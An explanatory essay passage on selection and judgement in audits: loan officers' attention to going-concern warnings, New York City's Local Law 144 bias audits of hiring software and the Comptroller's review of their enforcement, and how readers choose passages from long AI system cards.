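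Jarvinen, Myllymaki and colleagues found a similar effect among professionals when they tracked the eyes of loan officers reading company accounts. Some of the accounts came with a "going-concern" paragraph, in which the auditor warns that the company may not survive. The officers paid more attention to the audit report when it contained this warning, especially if one of the four largest audit firms had signed it. They also turned quickly to the information that the paragraph named most explicitly. The study extends the earlier finding to a different kind of passage, so it isn't an exact replication. The effect of the signature suggests that who flags a passage influences how seriously people take the flag.

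Other evidence suggests that pointing out an issue may not be enough to change what readers conclude. *When Do Key Audit Matters Make Sense* (2020) draws on earlier research in which people who already know about an issue process new information less thoroughly and tend to look for confirmation of their beliefs. In a later experiment, clearer wording helped less sceptical investors when the issue was unfamiliar to them, and more sceptical ones when it was familiar. Early studies of share prices also found no broad market reaction to key audit matters. Investors may have already known about the issues, or the passages may change where people look more than what they conclude.

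### Hiring software in New York City

Audits of AI systems have a much shorter history. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs and promotions. They must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use it. The central measure in these audits is

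impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 30% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. By a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that plays a large enough part in an employment decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit uses no such software, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it. The researchers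 call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. But the 18 employers may not be typical, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that its software falls outside the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employers use such software and 40 of them would fail the 0.8 test. If 20% of those that pass publish an audit and only 2% of those that fail do, about 94% of the published audits will show a pass, even though only 60% of the employers would pass. Every published audit could be accurate and the public would still be misled about the software in use. Measuring this effect in New York would require auditing some employers that did not volunteer.

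The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited this work in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department had received two complaints about hiring software in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaints line did not reach the right department.

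Complaints would be a flawed cue even if the telephone system worked perfectly, because the employers that hide their software most completely would attract the fewest. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software if they don't know that it assessed them, and an employer may have failed to provide the notice that should tell them.

The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The choice of companies cannot explain the difference, so the two teams either looked at different material for each company or judged the same material differently.

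If all 17 cases were genuine and included the one the department found, its reviewers had found about 6% of the known problems among companies they had already chosen to inspect. Reviewing ten times as many companies in the same way would have uncovered more cases but also cleared many companies that deserved a closer look. The Comptroller's figure is also uncertain, because the cases were only potential violations, the auditors may have applied a stricter reading of a law that leaves employers considerable discretion, and a company's website can change between two reviews.

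The two New York studies concern different parts of the same problem. The low number of published audits mainly reflects selection, since employers influence which software anyone gets to see. The gap between one case and 17 mainly reflects judgement, or at least how thoroughly someone examines a company after choosing it. A second team can measure that difference only by rechecking the same items. The Comptroller's review was so useful because it rechecked the department's 32 companies. If it had examined 32 different ones, either selection or judgement could have explained the gap.

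### Reading a long system card

The public learns about the safety of a large AI model mostly through its system card, but few people read a whole one. Many rely on notes that somebody else has published. The developer chooses which transcripts and tests to describe in the card, and the writer of the notes then chooses which parts of the card to include.

In two sets of notes, the writers openly state the cues they used at this last stage, though these examples don't show how most people read a card. One set includes a warning that it over-represents concerning passages. In the other, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, thezvi says the focus is on what is new.

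Choosing by concern is a form of risk-based selection and has the same justification. A reader with limited time would rather know about an attempt to steal credentials than about 20 tests that went well. But the notes then overstate how often things go wrong. Suppose a card has 300 pages, 30 of them worrying, and the notes cover 20 of the worrying pages and ten of the others. Two-thirds of the notes would be about worrying behaviour, compared with a tenth of the card. Readers can tell from the warning that the share in the notes is too high, but not by how much.

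Readers who have read the previous card can save a lot of time by concentrating on what has changed, since much of the text may describe the same tests in the same words. The risk is that they will overlook old problems. If a developer reports the same weakness in three cards in a row, the third report may be the most important, because it means that two attempts to fix it have failed or that nobody has tried. Dropped tests are also easy to miss, because the new card has no passage about them and the reader has to compare the two tables of contents to notice they are gone.

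Each cue can catch some passages the other misses, so a worrying passage that has not changed can still appear in notes selected by concern. Neither cue helps much with a passage that sounds routine but has a serious implication, such as a sentence in the methods explaining that a monitor covered only part of the traffic. A reader could also sample pages at random. Twenty pages from the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would take about 40 minutes at two minutes a page, with a 28% chance of including at least one page of any given five-page topic. That is a weak way to find a particular topic, but it would give the reader a rough idea of what the rest of the card is like, which neither set of notes is meant to provide.
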